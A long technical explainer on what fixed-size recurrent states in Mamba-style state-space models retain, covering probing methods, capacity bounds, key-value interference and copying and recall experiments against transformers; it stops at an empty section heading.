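# Probing Fixed-Size Recurrent States for Retained and Overwritten Context

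## What a fixed-size state holds and what a probe of it measures

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts each token from those before it. A transformer, the most common design, keeps a separate record of every earlier token. A recurrent language model stores everything it keeps from the text in its recurrent state, a set of numbers whose size stays the same however long the text grows. State-space models (SSMs) such as Mamba are recurrent models that update this state linearly at each token. Because a fixed-size state cannot hold an unlimited text, some earlier tokens must fade or disappear from it. The state also has no labels showing which token a given number came from.

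Suppose a prompt contains a phone book with "John Doe: 3948874628" near the top, followed by 150 more entries, and ends with a request for John Doe's number. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested two models built on Mamba-2 with phone books like this. Each prompt named the person to look up both before and after the phone book, so a model could in principle keep only that person's number. Accuracy still fell as the phone book grew longer. But we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the ten digits ever entered the state or, if they did, whether they are still there.

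### A growing cache and a fixed state

In a transformer's attention layer, every token produces a key, a value and a query, each a vector. The layer stores the key and value in the KV cache. To process a new token, it compares that token's query with every stored key and returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, attribute both the effectiveness and the inefficiency of attention to its not compressing the text. The ten digits of John Doe's number have ten entries in each layer's cache, and an investigator can locate them there, although the model may still give them too little weight.

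A recurrent layer has no such entries. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the layer as giving up item-by-item access to the past in exchange for one merged state. *ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical consequence for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens, a large model checks them, and the system discards the ones that fail. With a KV cache, the system only has to move a pointer back to discard them. A recurrent state has already blended in the rejected tokens, and there is no quick way to undo the update, so serving software such as vLLM saves a full copy of the state after every draft token.

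The sizes explain why developers accept this. Nemotron-3-Super, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, is a hybrid with layers of both kinds. By the count of Liou and colleagues, each of its attention layers adds half a kibibyte to the cache per token, while each Mamba-2 layer has a state of 4 mebibytes at any length. The two are equal at 8,192 tokens, and at ten times that length the cache is ten times as large as the state. (The comparison is in bytes as deployed, with the state in 32-bit numbers and the cache in 8-bit ones.)

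Nemotron-3-Super has 40 Mamba-2 layers and only 8 attention layers. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B has 36 fixed-state layers and 12 attention layers. *SketchSSM* (Kwon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) profiles two more hybrids, Qwen3.8 Flash-Next and GLM 5.3 Flash, whose developers also replaced most of the attention layers. What a fixed-size state retains therefore matters for models in current use, although the remaining attention layers can make up for some of what the states lose.

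### The update and the read-out

At each token a Mamba layer computes

h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t · h_t

in the notation of Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, the paper that introduced Mamba-2. Here x_t is the current token's representation as it reaches the layer, h_t is the state after that token, and y_t is the read-out, the layer's own extraction of something from the state. A_t holds factors between 0 and 1 that shrink the old state. B_t sets where in the state the new input goes, and C_t sets which combination of the state's numbers comes out.

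The layer computes all three from the current token. A_t depends on the token only through the selection gate Δ_t: A_t = exp(Δ_t A), where A is a learned negative constant. The layer also multiplies the write by Δ_t. A large Δ_t therefore writes the current token strongly into its part of the state and erases much of what was there, while a Δ_t near zero leaves that part almost unchanged and the token almost unrecorded.

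Gu and Dao show that with a state of one number, and with A = −1 and B = 1, the update reduces to

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

with g_t between 0 and 1. Say a digit arrives when g is 0.5, so half of its value enters the state. If twenty tokens with g = 0.1 follow, the digit's share shrinks to 0.5 × 0.9²⁰, or about 0.06. If the same twenty tokens have g = 0.01, the share is still about 0.41. How long a token lasts depends on the gates of the tokens after it at least as much as on its own.

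Letting the coefficients vary with the input can make a model much more accurate. In the Selective Copying task, a model must reproduce certain tokens scattered at random intervals among filler. Gu and Dao measured 18.3 per cent accuracy on this task for a network with constant coefficients and 97.0 per cent after making them depend on the input.

Each layer has its own state. The 8-billion-parameter model in the phone-book experiments has 56 layers, each with a state of 1,048,576 numbers. In the deeper layers, x_t represents more than a single token because earlier layers have mixed other parts of the text into it.

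### The state as a store of pairs

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and all the channels of a head share one decay factor. The state of a head is then a matrix, and the same two equations take a form that resembles attention:

S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The key k_t corresponds to B_t, the value v_t to the input, and the query q_t to C_t, while α_t is the decay. The term v_t k_tᵀ is an outer product, a table of each number in the value multiplied by each number in the key. The state is thus a decayed sum of these tables, one per token. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) proved in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that linearised attention, the version of this sum without decay, is formally equivalent to a type of network from the early 1990s whose memory is a sum of outer products.

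Leaving decay aside, the read-out S q equals (k_1·q) v_1 + (k_2·q) v_2 + ..., a sum of all the stored values, each weighted by the similarity between its key and the query. Suppose every key has length 1 and the query equals the key for John Doe. The read-out then contains his value in full, plus every other value in proportion to the overlap between its key and his. If only one other key overlaps his, by 0.3, the layer returns his value plus 0.3 times that key's value. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) states that a lossless read-out requires the query to be orthogonal to the keys of all the other stored pairs. Keys of 128 numbers, the size in Nemotron-3-Super, allow at most 128 mutually orthogonal directions, so some overlap is unavoidable over a long text, and the error it adds to the read-out is called interference.

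### Four fates behind one wrong answer

Any of four failures can make the model print the wrong digits for John Doe's number. The gate may have been nearly shut when the digits arrived, so the layer wrote them only weakly. The layer may have written them well, but later tokens made them decay. A later write to the same or a similar key may have overwritten them. Or the digits may still be in the state, but the read-out fails to retrieve them.

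Weak writing and decay are hard to tell apart, even with full access to the state. In the one-number example, a share of 0.06 can come from a strong write that fades over twenty tokens or from a weak write that doesn't fade. A snapshot at the end of the prompt is the same in both cases, so separating them requires looking at the state just after the digits and again later.

As *Muir* (2026) points out, decay scales a whole channel of the state and cannot remove one key-value pair without also fading the others stored along that channel. Removing a single pair requires an update that first looks up what the state holds under the current key. DeltaNet and its successors do this with the delta rule, which *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) describes as erasing old information correlated with the key before writing the new value. Mamba-2's update is additive and has no such lookup.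 If the phone book lists John Doe twice with different numbers, Mamba-2 writes the second without checking for the first, and a query for John Doe then returns a blend of both. Interference has made the older number hard to read, but no write has removed it. *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) notes that conflicting pairs of this kind can accumulate in additive memories in general.

Read-out failures are the most varied. The query may match John Doe's key poorly, other values may overwhelm his, or later layers may not use y_t even when it carries the digit. Failures at different stages also combine, since a weakly written digit needs less decay to fall below the interference from everything else.

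### Present, decodable, used

Asking whether the model "still has" the number runs together three conditions that need different tests.

The number is *present* if the state depends on the number's value, so that some decoder, however complex, could recover it. This is a weak condition because the decay factors in the update are greater than zero. In exact arithmetic, decay alone therefore never reduces a token's contribution to zero. Only rounding or a later write that happens to cancel the contribution can do that.

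Information is *decodable* from a state if a stated type of probe recovers it better than a suitable control does. Decodability depends on the probe, because a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums, can fail where a larger decoder succeeds.

Information from the context is *used* if changing its trace in the state changes the model's output in the corresponding way. Only an intervention can show this, so Yarden and colleagues treat their probe scores as correlational.

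A token must be present in the state to be decodable or used, but neither property implies the other. Kwon and colleagues took three hybrid models with queries of 128 numbers and approximated each query by a combination of four fixed directions. The approximate read-outs kept between 88.4 and 97.5 per cent of the original energy (the squared length of the output vectors), averaged over heads. Most of what a layer extracts at a given step thus comes through a few directions, so a probe with access to every number in the state can decode content that contributes little to the model's own read-outs.

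The rest of the state is still used. On four retrieval tasks with 16,000 tokens of context, Kwon and colleagues found that reading through an average of four directions per head lowered recall by at most 0.4 percentage points, but deleting three quarters of the state cut it from 98 per cent or more to between 43 and 77 per cent. Part of that drop may come from deletion errors that feed into later updates, but content that contributes little to one read-out can evidently matter to another.

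### How to train and test a probe

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the basic idea of probing as training a classifier, the probe, to predict some property from a model's representations. The experimenter freezes the model's weights, runs the model on many texts, records its representations along with the correct value of the property, and trains the probe on those records.

To probe the state, Yarden and colleagues replaced each phone number with one of 20 single-token professions, because ten random digits make an awkward target for a classifier. They generated 15,000 prompts for each model and condition. They recorded the state right after the profession in the target entry and again after later professions in the prompt, up to 64 times per prompt for training. For each layer, they flattened the state into a list of 1,048,576 numbers and trained a linear probe to predict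 the target's profession.

Such a probe has about 21 million weights, and four fifths of the prompts, 12,000 in all, were used to train it. A probe that large could memorise its training data, so only its score on the remaining fifth counts. The data has to be split by prompt rather than by individual state, because all the states from one prompt share the same right answer. A probe trained on some of those states could recognise the prompt from the others and give the answer it had memorised. Yarden and colleagues kept all the states from each prompt on the same side of the split.

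With 20 equally likely professions, guessing scores 5 per cent. A probe must beat that to show retention, but directly after the target entry it can do so just by picking up the latest profession in the text, which is also the target's. Scores taken many entries later are better evidence of retention, because by then a book of 150 entries has mentioned each profession seven or eight times on average, and the probe has to find the one that belongs to the target.

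A good score may also come partly from the probe rather than the state. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes probes as measuring how easily one can decode information, and reports the concern that a large probe may learn the task itself. Researchers therefore compare probes with controls, such as tasks with arbitrary labels.

### Which numbers to probe

A probe can be attached to a Mamba model in at least three places, and it measures something different at each. The recurrent state carries information over long distances. Before it, each layer has a short convolution that mixes the current input with those of the few preceding tokens, which it keeps in a small buffer. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) treats this convolution as a local memory that feeds the state update. Finding the previous token in the buffer is not evidence that the recurrent state holds it.

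The third candidate is the residual stream, the representation that each layer receives, adds to and passes on. The model builds it anew at every token. In a pure Mamba model, information from far back in the text can reach it only when a layer reads that information out of its state. A probe of the residual stream therefore shows what the layers so far have extracted at that position, and can miss a token that is stored in the state but hasn't been read out.

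*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) compared the recurrent state with the residual stream in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, using lenses that turn internal numbers into a ranking of words. One prompt named a landmark in Seattle, but not the city, and asked about the northern border of the US state it is in. In block 28, one of Mamba-2's middle layers, the state lens ranked "Seattle" first from the end of the landmark's name to the last token of the prompt, while the word was readable only intermittently in the residual stream. Because the model derived "Seattle" rather than reading it in the prompt, this is only indirect evidence about how well the state retains tokens. The state lens also does not always give the clearer reading. In a question about emeralds, the intermediate answer "May" became readable late in the residual stream but never entered the state lens's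 top hundred words.

The choice between state and output also matters for interventions. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examined layer 39 of a Mamba model on sentences that call for the name of a recipient. Replacing the layer's recurrent state with one from another prompt affected the answer at positions all the way to the last token, while replacing its output to the residual stream affected the answer only at the last token. The layer carried the information in its state and output it at the end, so an experimenter who tested only the output would have found no effect at earlier positions.

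In hybrid models, the attention layers also write to the residual stream. If a probe finds John Doe's number there, the digits may have come from the KV cache, and the recurrent states may have lost them long before.

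## What can be proved about the capacity of a fixed-size state

A proof can cover every model with a given state size, whatever its weights and whatever decoder an experimenter attaches to it, while a probe yields results about one trained model on one set of prompts. The simplest such proof requires only counting the possible states.

### Copying a random string

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) analyzes any model with a finite set of possible states. One rule turns the current state and the next token into a new state, and another turns a state into an output token. A state of b bits has at most 2^b possible values. The definition doesn't limit the number of weights or the computation per token, so the result holds for Mamba, older recurrent networks and designs not yet built.

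In the copying task, the prompt contains L tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of size D, followed by a marker that signals the model to copy them. The model succeeds only if it outputs all L tokens correctly.

Let s be the state after the marker. The first output token depends only on s. The model takes that token as its next input, so the next state and the second output token also depend only on s. The same is true of every later token, so the whole output is a function of s, which we write G(s).

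Since s has at most 2^b values, G(s) has at most 2^b values too. The model copies a string correctly only if the string is one of these outputs. There are D^L equally likely strings, so

probability of a correct copy ≤ 2^b / D^L.

For example, a 10-bit state has 1,024 possible values. There are 676 two-letter strings, so the bound does not rule out perfect copying. There are 17,576 three-letter strings, and the model can copy at most 5.8 per cent of them. For four-letter strings, the limit is 0.2 per cent. In general, a model whose state has fewer than L log₂ D − 1 bits fails on more than half of all strings of length L from an alphabet of D symbols.

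If there are more strings than states, at least two strings must lead to the same state. These strings differ in at least one position, and no decoder can tell from the state which of the two tokens was there. But the proof doesn't identify the position. One model might keep the last thousand tokens perfectly and lose everything before them, while another keeps a rough summary of the whole text.

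Random strings are the hardest case. Ordinary English is much more predictable, so a good code needs fewer bits per token. By the same counting argument, the chance of success for text from any source is at most the combined probability of the 2^b most likely strings. This probability can be close to 1 even when D^L is far larger than 2^b.

### How a two-layer transformer copies longer strings

Jelassi and colleagues also construct a small transformer that copies very long strings. To choose the next token, it finds where the last n tokens of the copy occur in the original and outputs the token that follows them there.

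Each attention head in the first layer takes an equally weighted average of a window of recent tokens. Subtracting one scaled average from another can isolate a single token. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens, minus twice the average of the last two, gives the token two places back. With enough windows, the layer can list the last n tokens at every position. It stores the n tokens before each position as that position's key and the token at the position as the value. The query is the n most recent tokens, including the current one.

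The second layer compares the query with every key. A full match scores n, and any other key scores lower by at least a fixed margin. The layer multiplies the scores by a large constant, so nearly all the attention goes to the matching position, and the output is the token stored there. The first n tokens of the copy have fewer than n copied tokens before them, so the construction finds them by their distance from the start of the text and from the copy marker.

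This works if no sequence of n tokens occurs twice in the original, because a repeated sequence would match in two places. For uniformly random strings, the probability of a repeat is below L²/Dⁿ. With 26 letters and n = 5, a string of 300 letters contains a repeat less than 0.8 per cent of the time. Doubling n to 10 allows strings of a million letters at about the same risk. The length a transformer can copy therefore grows exponentially with n, while its layer width grows only linearly. Real documents repeat names and stock phrases, so this guarantee does not apply to them.

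The construction needs very little numerical precision, because the number of bits grows only as log log L. But it requires the special attention windows, which Jelassi and colleagues call Hard-ALiBi, and weights that they set by hand. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show whether training would find them.

The counting argument also applies to transformers. Their weights stay small, but Jelassi and colleagues point out that their growing KV cache is within logarithmic factors of the minimum memory any model needs for copying.

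### Recalling one item from many

If the question comes after the phone book, looking up John Doe's number cannot be done with a much smaller state than copying the whole text, even though the answer is only ten digits. The proof uses a game from communication theory.

Alice has a string of N bits. Bob has a position i and wants to know the bit at that position. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob can't reply. She doesn't know i, so her message has to work for every position. Bob could then use that one message to find the bit at each position and reconstruct her whole string. A message that always works must therefore have at least N bits.

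Suppose a recurrent model can do associative recall, which means returning the value paired with a given key. Alice writes her string as pairs, (1, x₁), (2, x₂) and so on, runs the model on them, and sends Bob the final state. Bob continues from that state, enters i as the query and gets xᵢ. The state is Alice's message, so it must be at least as large as the smallest message that would let Bob recover any xᵢ he chooses.

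Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, use this argument to prove that any recurrent model needs a state of Ω(N) bits, meaning at least some constant times N, for associative recall over N pairs. Their proof relies on a result that covers randomized strategies that may fail up to a third of the time, so the requirement holds even if some errors are allowed.

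Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, prove a similar result for four tasks: naming the token at a given position, associative recall, completing a phrase that occurred earlier, and deciding whether a token occurred more than a given number of times. A model whose memory grows more slowly than the text fails at all four once the text is long enough. Transformers of constant size can solve them. Letting the recurrent model write out intermediate steps before answering doesn't help, because it starts from the same state and Bob could run those steps himself.

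This limit can also apply to tasks that do not look like retrieval. Wen and colleagues consider a model that reads a list of connections between points and must decide whether they form a tree, a network with exactly one path between any two points. Alice encodes her string in the connections she lists, and Bob adds one more. Whether the result is a tree depends on whether two neighbouring bits of her string are equal, so the model must have kept the string.

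The Ω bound omits a constant, which we can calculate for this game. If Bob gets each of N random bits right with probability p, the message must have at least (1 − H(p))N bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). For 90 per cent accuracy this is 0.53N bits, and for two thirds it is 0.08N. The same inequality applies if Bob is a probe, so no probe can recover N random bits with 90 per cent accuracy from a state of fewer than 0.53N bits.

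### What the recall bounds assume

Both results need limits on precision, because a single number with unlimited digits could hold an entire text. Number the tokens from 0 to D − 1 and use the update

h_t = (h_(t−1) + x_t) / D.

In base D, the first digit of the state after the point is then the latest token, the second digit is the token before it, and so on. The update is linear with constant decay, and in exact arithmetic the state never loses a token. With 16 bits, the state can hold only three letters.

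Arora and colleagues require the state's entries to be bounded, and for Mamba they assume a constant number of bits per entry. Wen and colleagues let the number of bits per entry grow with the logarithm of the text length, which is enough for an entry to store a position in the text. Both results depend on the total number of bits in the state.

Arora and colleagues' corollary for Mamba needs a correction. It requires the number of channels plus the number of state entries per channel to grow in proportion to N. But a Mamba layer's state size is the product of those two numbers, as the paper's own formula shows elsewhere. The theorem therefore supports a requirement on the product, which is much easier to meet.

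Both proofs also put the query last, so the state must store enough to answer every possible question. If the name comes first, as in the prompts of Yarden and colleagues, the state only needs to store one ten-digit number, about 33 bits, so the bounds can't explain failures there. Jelassi and colleagues note that looking up a sequence takes much less memory when the prompt gives the sequence in advance.

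These results also do not apply to hybrid models, whose attention layers keep a growing cache. Wen and colleagues prove that a recurrent model with just one transformer layer added at the end can solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, provided the model can write out intermediate steps.

### Interference in a matrix state

A counting argument assumes that a model can use its bits optimally. Mamba-2 can only add its key-value pairs together in one matrix per head, so overlapping keys interfere by an amount we can calculate.

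Suppose a state stores N key-value pairs without decay, all keys and values have length 1, and the query equals the first key, k₁. The read-out is then the first value plus an error, which is the sum of the other N − 1 values, each multiplied by the overlap between its key and k₁. To estimate the size of this error, assume the keys are independent random directions in d dimensions.

The overlap between two such keys averages zero, since it is as likely to be negative as positive. Its square averages 1/d, which we can show by choosing axes so that k₁ points along the first one. The overlap is then the first coordinate of the other key. The squares of that key's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, so each averages 1/d.

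Next, expand the squared length of the interference. Each of the N − 1 unwanted values contributes its squared overlap, which averages 1/d. The remaining terms each contain the product of two different overlaps, and these average zero because the keys are independent. So

average squared error = (N − 1)/d.

With d = 128 and N = 33, the squared length of the noise is 32/128, or a quarter, so the noise is half the size of the signal. With 129 pairs, the two are equal. If a head stored one pair for each of the 151 entries in John Doe's phone book, the noise would be slightly larger than the signal.

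The answer can still be correct despite this noise. Suppose the values are also random directions, in 64 dimensions, and the next step picks the candidate that best matches the read-out. The noise is spread over all 64 dimensions, so only about an eighth of its length lies along any one direction. With 151 pairs, the correct value scores about 1, give or take 0.14, while the scores of wrong candidates scatter around zero by about 0.2. With only 20 candidates, the correct one will almost always score highest. With a vocabulary of 256,000, some wrong candidates will score much higher by chance, so errors become more likely.

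Real keys aren't random, which can reduce or increase the error. Training may push the keys of important items apart, but similar entries may have similar keys. If 32 other keys all overlap John Doe's by 0.3 and their values point in unrelated directions, the average squared error is 32 × 0.09, or about 2.9, more than ten times the figure for random keys.

The derivation is relevant to more models than Mamba-2. Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, classifies recurrent models by whether one fixed change of coordinates lets every number in the state evolve separately. The class for which this is possible includes Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Mamba-3 and several other designs. Rochau proves that if each token's coefficients depend only on that token, what a model in this class reads from its state has the form of linear attention with extra decay factors. DeltaNet, which edits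 what it has stored under a key, is generally not in this class.

### The bound for an 8-billion-parameter model

How long must a text be before the counting bound matters in practice? *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model that Yarden and colleagues later tested on phone books. In each of its 56 layers, the state consists of 128 matrices, one per head, of 64 × 128 numbers. The whole state therefore contains

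56 × 128 × 64 × 128 = 58,720,256 numbers.

If 16 bits of each number are usable, the state can hold about 940 million bits. A random token from the model's vocabulary of 256,000 takes log₂ 256,000, or about 18 bits, so the state can hold at most about 52 million random tokens. Codestral-Mamba, the other model in the phone-book tests, has 64 layers of the same size and a vocabulary of 32,768, so its limit is about 72 million.

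The 16 bits are an assumption. Rounding and decay may leave fewer usable bits, and perhaps some layers store nothing useful about the exact tokens. But the limit stays high under much harsher assumptions about the Mamba-2 model:

| Part of the state in use | Usable bits per number | Limit in random tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 56 layers | 16 | 52 million |
| All 56 layers | 1 | 3.3 million |
| One layer | 16 | 930,000 |
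| One layer | 1 | 58,000 |
| One head | 16 | 7,300 |

Yarden and colleagues tested this model on phone books of up to 200 entries. Two hundred random ten-digit numbers contain about 6,600 bits, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the 940 million. The names add to this, but the total is still a very small fraction of the 940 million.

The bound also implies a more sudden failure than the one observed. A model limited only by its number of bits could copy perfectly up to about 52 million tokens, but each further token would divide its highest possible success rate by 256,000, so it would then fail almost completely. Accuracy on phone books falls gradually, and at lengths thousands of times shorter.

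Jelassi and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They calculate that even 1,000 32-bit numbers can store at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and they note that the larger Mamba models in their own copying tests failed despite having enough bits. Wen and colleagues are less careful in citing the poor phone-book results of Mamba and Mamba-2 in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* as an empirical example of the limit they prove. Those prompts were about 1,000 tokens long, and the counting bound for the Mamba-2 model is about 50,000 times that length.

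To come close to the bound, a model would have to use its whole state as an efficient code for exact tokens, and Mamba-2's design makes that difficult. A single head has enough bits for 7,300 random tokens, but it can return at most 128 values without any interference, because its keys have only 128 dimensions. The heads are also divided into eight groups of 16 that share keys and queries, so two keys that overlap in one head overlap in the other 15 as well. Moreover, training to predict the next token of ordinary text doesn't require an efficient code for random strings. The state has more than enough bits for a text of a few thousand tokens, so when such a model fails on one, the cause must be how it writes, keeps or reads the information.

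## How recurrent models and transformers compare on copying and recall

The counting bound would allow a large recurrent model to copy millions of tokens. Only experiments can show whether training produces such a model, and those run since 2024 have changed the answer considerably.

### Learning to copy from scratch

Jelassi and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters, to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. They also trained an LSTM, an older recurrent design, but limited it to about 40 million parameters because larger ones were hard to train. A copy counted as correct only if every letter matched. Mamba needed about a hundred times as many examples as the transformer to learn the task, and the LSTM did not learn it at all.

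In another experiment, they trained each model on strings of at most 50 letters until it copied such strings perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000 letters. The accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately beyond 50 letters. The transformers lost accuracy more gradually, and one with the Hard-ALiBi windows from the proof stayed almost perfect up to 1,000 letters.

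A thousand random letters contain about 4,700 bits, which 150 32-bit numbers could hold, so a lack of space in its state is unlikely to explain Mamba's collapse. The model seems to have learned a way of copying that works only at the lengths it trained on.

Recall also depends on whether the question comes before or after the string. Jelassi and colleagues trained models on strings of at most 30 tokens, then gave them a short sequence from a longer string and asked for the tokens that follow it. When the sequence came after the string, Mamba did poorly, while the transformers lost little accuracy up to 100 tokens. When the sequence came first, the model had much less to remember, and Mamba handled the longer strings perfectly and beat two of the transformers.

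This makes the phone-book failures of the 8-billion-parameter Mamba-2 model more puzzling, since Yarden and colleagues also put the name first. One difference is that the small models were trained on exactly this task, whereas a general language model has to learn it from ordinary text.

### Phone books and pretrained models

Jelassi and colleagues compared two families of general language models, Mamba and the Pythia transformers, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile, a large text collection, with the same tokenizer. The Mamba models were generally slightly better at predicting the Pile's text, so any advantage for Pythia on recall was not due to better language modelling overall.

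Each phone-book prompt listed names and numbers, gave two worked examples, and ended with a request for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, even the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba at copying passages from the web, where the prompt contained two copies of a passage and the first word of a third. On questions about a paragraph, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well when the paragraph was short, but Mamba's scores fell faster as paragraphs got longer.

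Jelassi and colleagues also tested copying on passages with their words shuffled. Both model families did worse, Mamba more so, and the largest Mamba copied no string of 300 tokens correctly. The researchers attribute this to the fixed-size state, because shuffled text is harder to compress. But 300 tokens take no more space to store than the thousand random letters above. Shuffling also removes the grammar that helps a model guess the next word, and a model with only a weak trace of the passage relies more on such guesses.

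These comparisons, like the phone-book tests in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, are now mainly of historical interest. They showed that the early Mamba models recalled less than transformers that predicted text about equally well, but they couldn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of its training.

### Recall and the size of the state

Phone books test several skills at once, including understanding the request and writing out ten digits in order. Multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which the paper *Zoology* introduced in 2023, removes most of these. A sequence lists key-value pairs and then repeats some of the keys:

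K 7 R 2 M 9 T 4 → M ? K ? T ?

The correct answers are 9, 7 and 4. Each sequence has new random pairs, so a model can't learn the answers during training. It also can't answer all the queries by keeping a single pair.

Arora and colleagues used MQAR to measure how recall depends on memory. They trained six kinds of model on sequences of 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs, and tested them on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs. For each kind, they varied settings that change the state's size, such as model width. Recall almost always improved with a larger state. Attention had perfect recall, but its cache grows with the text.

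Models with states of equal size could still differ widely in recall. Among the existing designs, Mamba made the best use of a small state, while Hyena and H3, which rely on long convolutions, did much worse. Arora and colleagues' design, Based, combines linear attention with ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens. It recalled more than Mamba with the same amount of memory.

The difference also appeared in language models, although average scores barely showed it. Arora and colleagues trained a transformer and a Mamba model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens. The transformer had a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 7.26, and Mamba had 7.48. On common-sense questions with short prompts, the transformer scored 47.6 per cent and Mamba 46.8. But on FDA, a benchmark that asks for particular details from documents, the transformer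 scored 73.2 per cent and Mamba 12.9.

### How much of the gap is optimisation

A recurrent model may score badly on MQAR because no setting of its weights would do better, or because training failed to find a better one. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, tested the second possibility with more than 3,000 training runs. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, using values spaced much more closely than those in *Zoology*.

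Transformers solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba scored near zero at most rates and near 100 per cent within a narrow range that a coarser search could miss. With the right rate, it solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width, although earlier experiments had suggested it could not. DeltaNet, which replaces stored values instead of only adding to them, was about as easy to train as a transformer.

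Copying showed the same narrow window, and the shape of the model mattered too:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

If every channel has the same number of state entries, the 24-layer Mamba has about 45 per cent more state in total than the wide one, yet it copied far less. So total state size cannot explain these scores. The wide model has more state in each layer, which may matter more when a single layer has to store the string.

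For the short sequences in their experiments, the evidence supports Okpekpe and Orvieto's conclusion that transformers and state-space models differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. The conclusion is too strong as a general claim, because the copying theorem holds for any learning rate once the text is long enough. A low score from a recurrent model means little unless the experimenter has searched the learning rate carefully. Okpekpe and Orvieto's copying scores do not explain why Mamba fails on strings longer than those it trained on.

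### Comparing models with states of equal size

Recurrent designs differ in several parts, so comparing whole models doesn't show which part helps recall. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one part at a time in one-layer models with states of 1,024 numbers and about 29,000 parameters. Their preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and results from such small models are weak evidence about large ones. But the models take little compute to train, and most of the main comparisons used ten or more runs with different random starting points.

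Adding the short convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, had the largest effect. With 32 pairs to recall, it raised accuracy from 52 to 98 per cent for Gated DeltaNet, which combines DeltaNet's replacement rule with decay, and from 15 to 59 per cent for a simplified Mamba-2.

A plausible reason is that the convolution brings the previous token into the current computation. Each value comes right after its key, and the layer has to store the value under that key when it arrives. A transformer normally needs an extra layer for this, as in the two-layer construction for copying. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's tests, a one-layer transformer scored 2 per cent on MQAR without a convolution and 99 per cent with one.

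However, Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the convolution makes little difference to a well-tuned Mamba. Their one-layer model scored 99 per cent with the convolution and 98 per cent without it. Boesch and Wee checked this by trying three learning rates. Gated DeltaNet without a convolution rose to 87 per cent, so much of its apparent dependence on one was due to tuning, but their Mamba-2 without a convolution never exceeded 17 per cent.

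The disagreement about Mamba is unresolved because the two papers used different versions of it and Boesch and Wee's models were very narrow. Boesch and Wee also used a simplified implementation of Mamba-2 that trained poorly. The official implementation, which includes a convolution, reached 87 per cent at the same state size and learning rate, and 96 per cent after tuning.

Replacing stored values, as DeltaNet does, helped much less once both versions of a model had the convolution. In one comparison at 32 pairs, accuracy was 99 per cent with replacement and 96 per cent without. In Boesch and Wee's first three runs, decay appeared to lower recall by 32 percentage points. After 20 runs, the models with and without decay did not differ significantly, although the paper's discussion still repeats the earlier figure.

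### A failure that more training distance removed

In a second task, Boesch and Wee put only four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by distracting tokens and a single query. Two-layer transformers always answered correctly. Three kinds of recurrent model, including the Gated DeltaNet that had recalled 32 pairs almost perfectly, scored at chance (about 2 per cent) in all 45 runs, at sequence lengths of 64, 128 and 256 tokens.

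Lack of capacity cannot explain why a model that can store 32 pairs fails on four. Gradual decay is also an unlikely cause, because it should make accuracy fall with distance, but accuracy was already at chance for the shortest sequences.

Boesch and Wee changed only the training. They varied the distance between the pairs and the query from zero to the maximum, and always tested at the maximum. With sequences of 64 tokens, seven of ten runs scored above 80 per cent, and several were perfect. Without the change, none of five runs had scored above chance.

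They attribute the original failure to the sparse training signal, since a single answer at the end of a long sequence gives the model little guidance on what to store and what to ignore. More answers should then have helped, but with four per sequence and without the varied distances, only one run in ten succeeded. Training at short distances seems to matter more than the number of answers.

In most of these runs, the model also read each sequence backwards, which an ordinary language model can't do. A forward-only version succeeded in five out of ten runs. For 512 tokens, increasing the distance on a fixed schedule failed in all six runs, but increasing it only while the model remained accurate succeeded in all six. Boesch and Wee report that the method also worked in language models of 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, but that these models had learned to retrieve only particular symbols,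 since they scored at chance on tokens outside the range they were trained on.

### Recall in ordinary text

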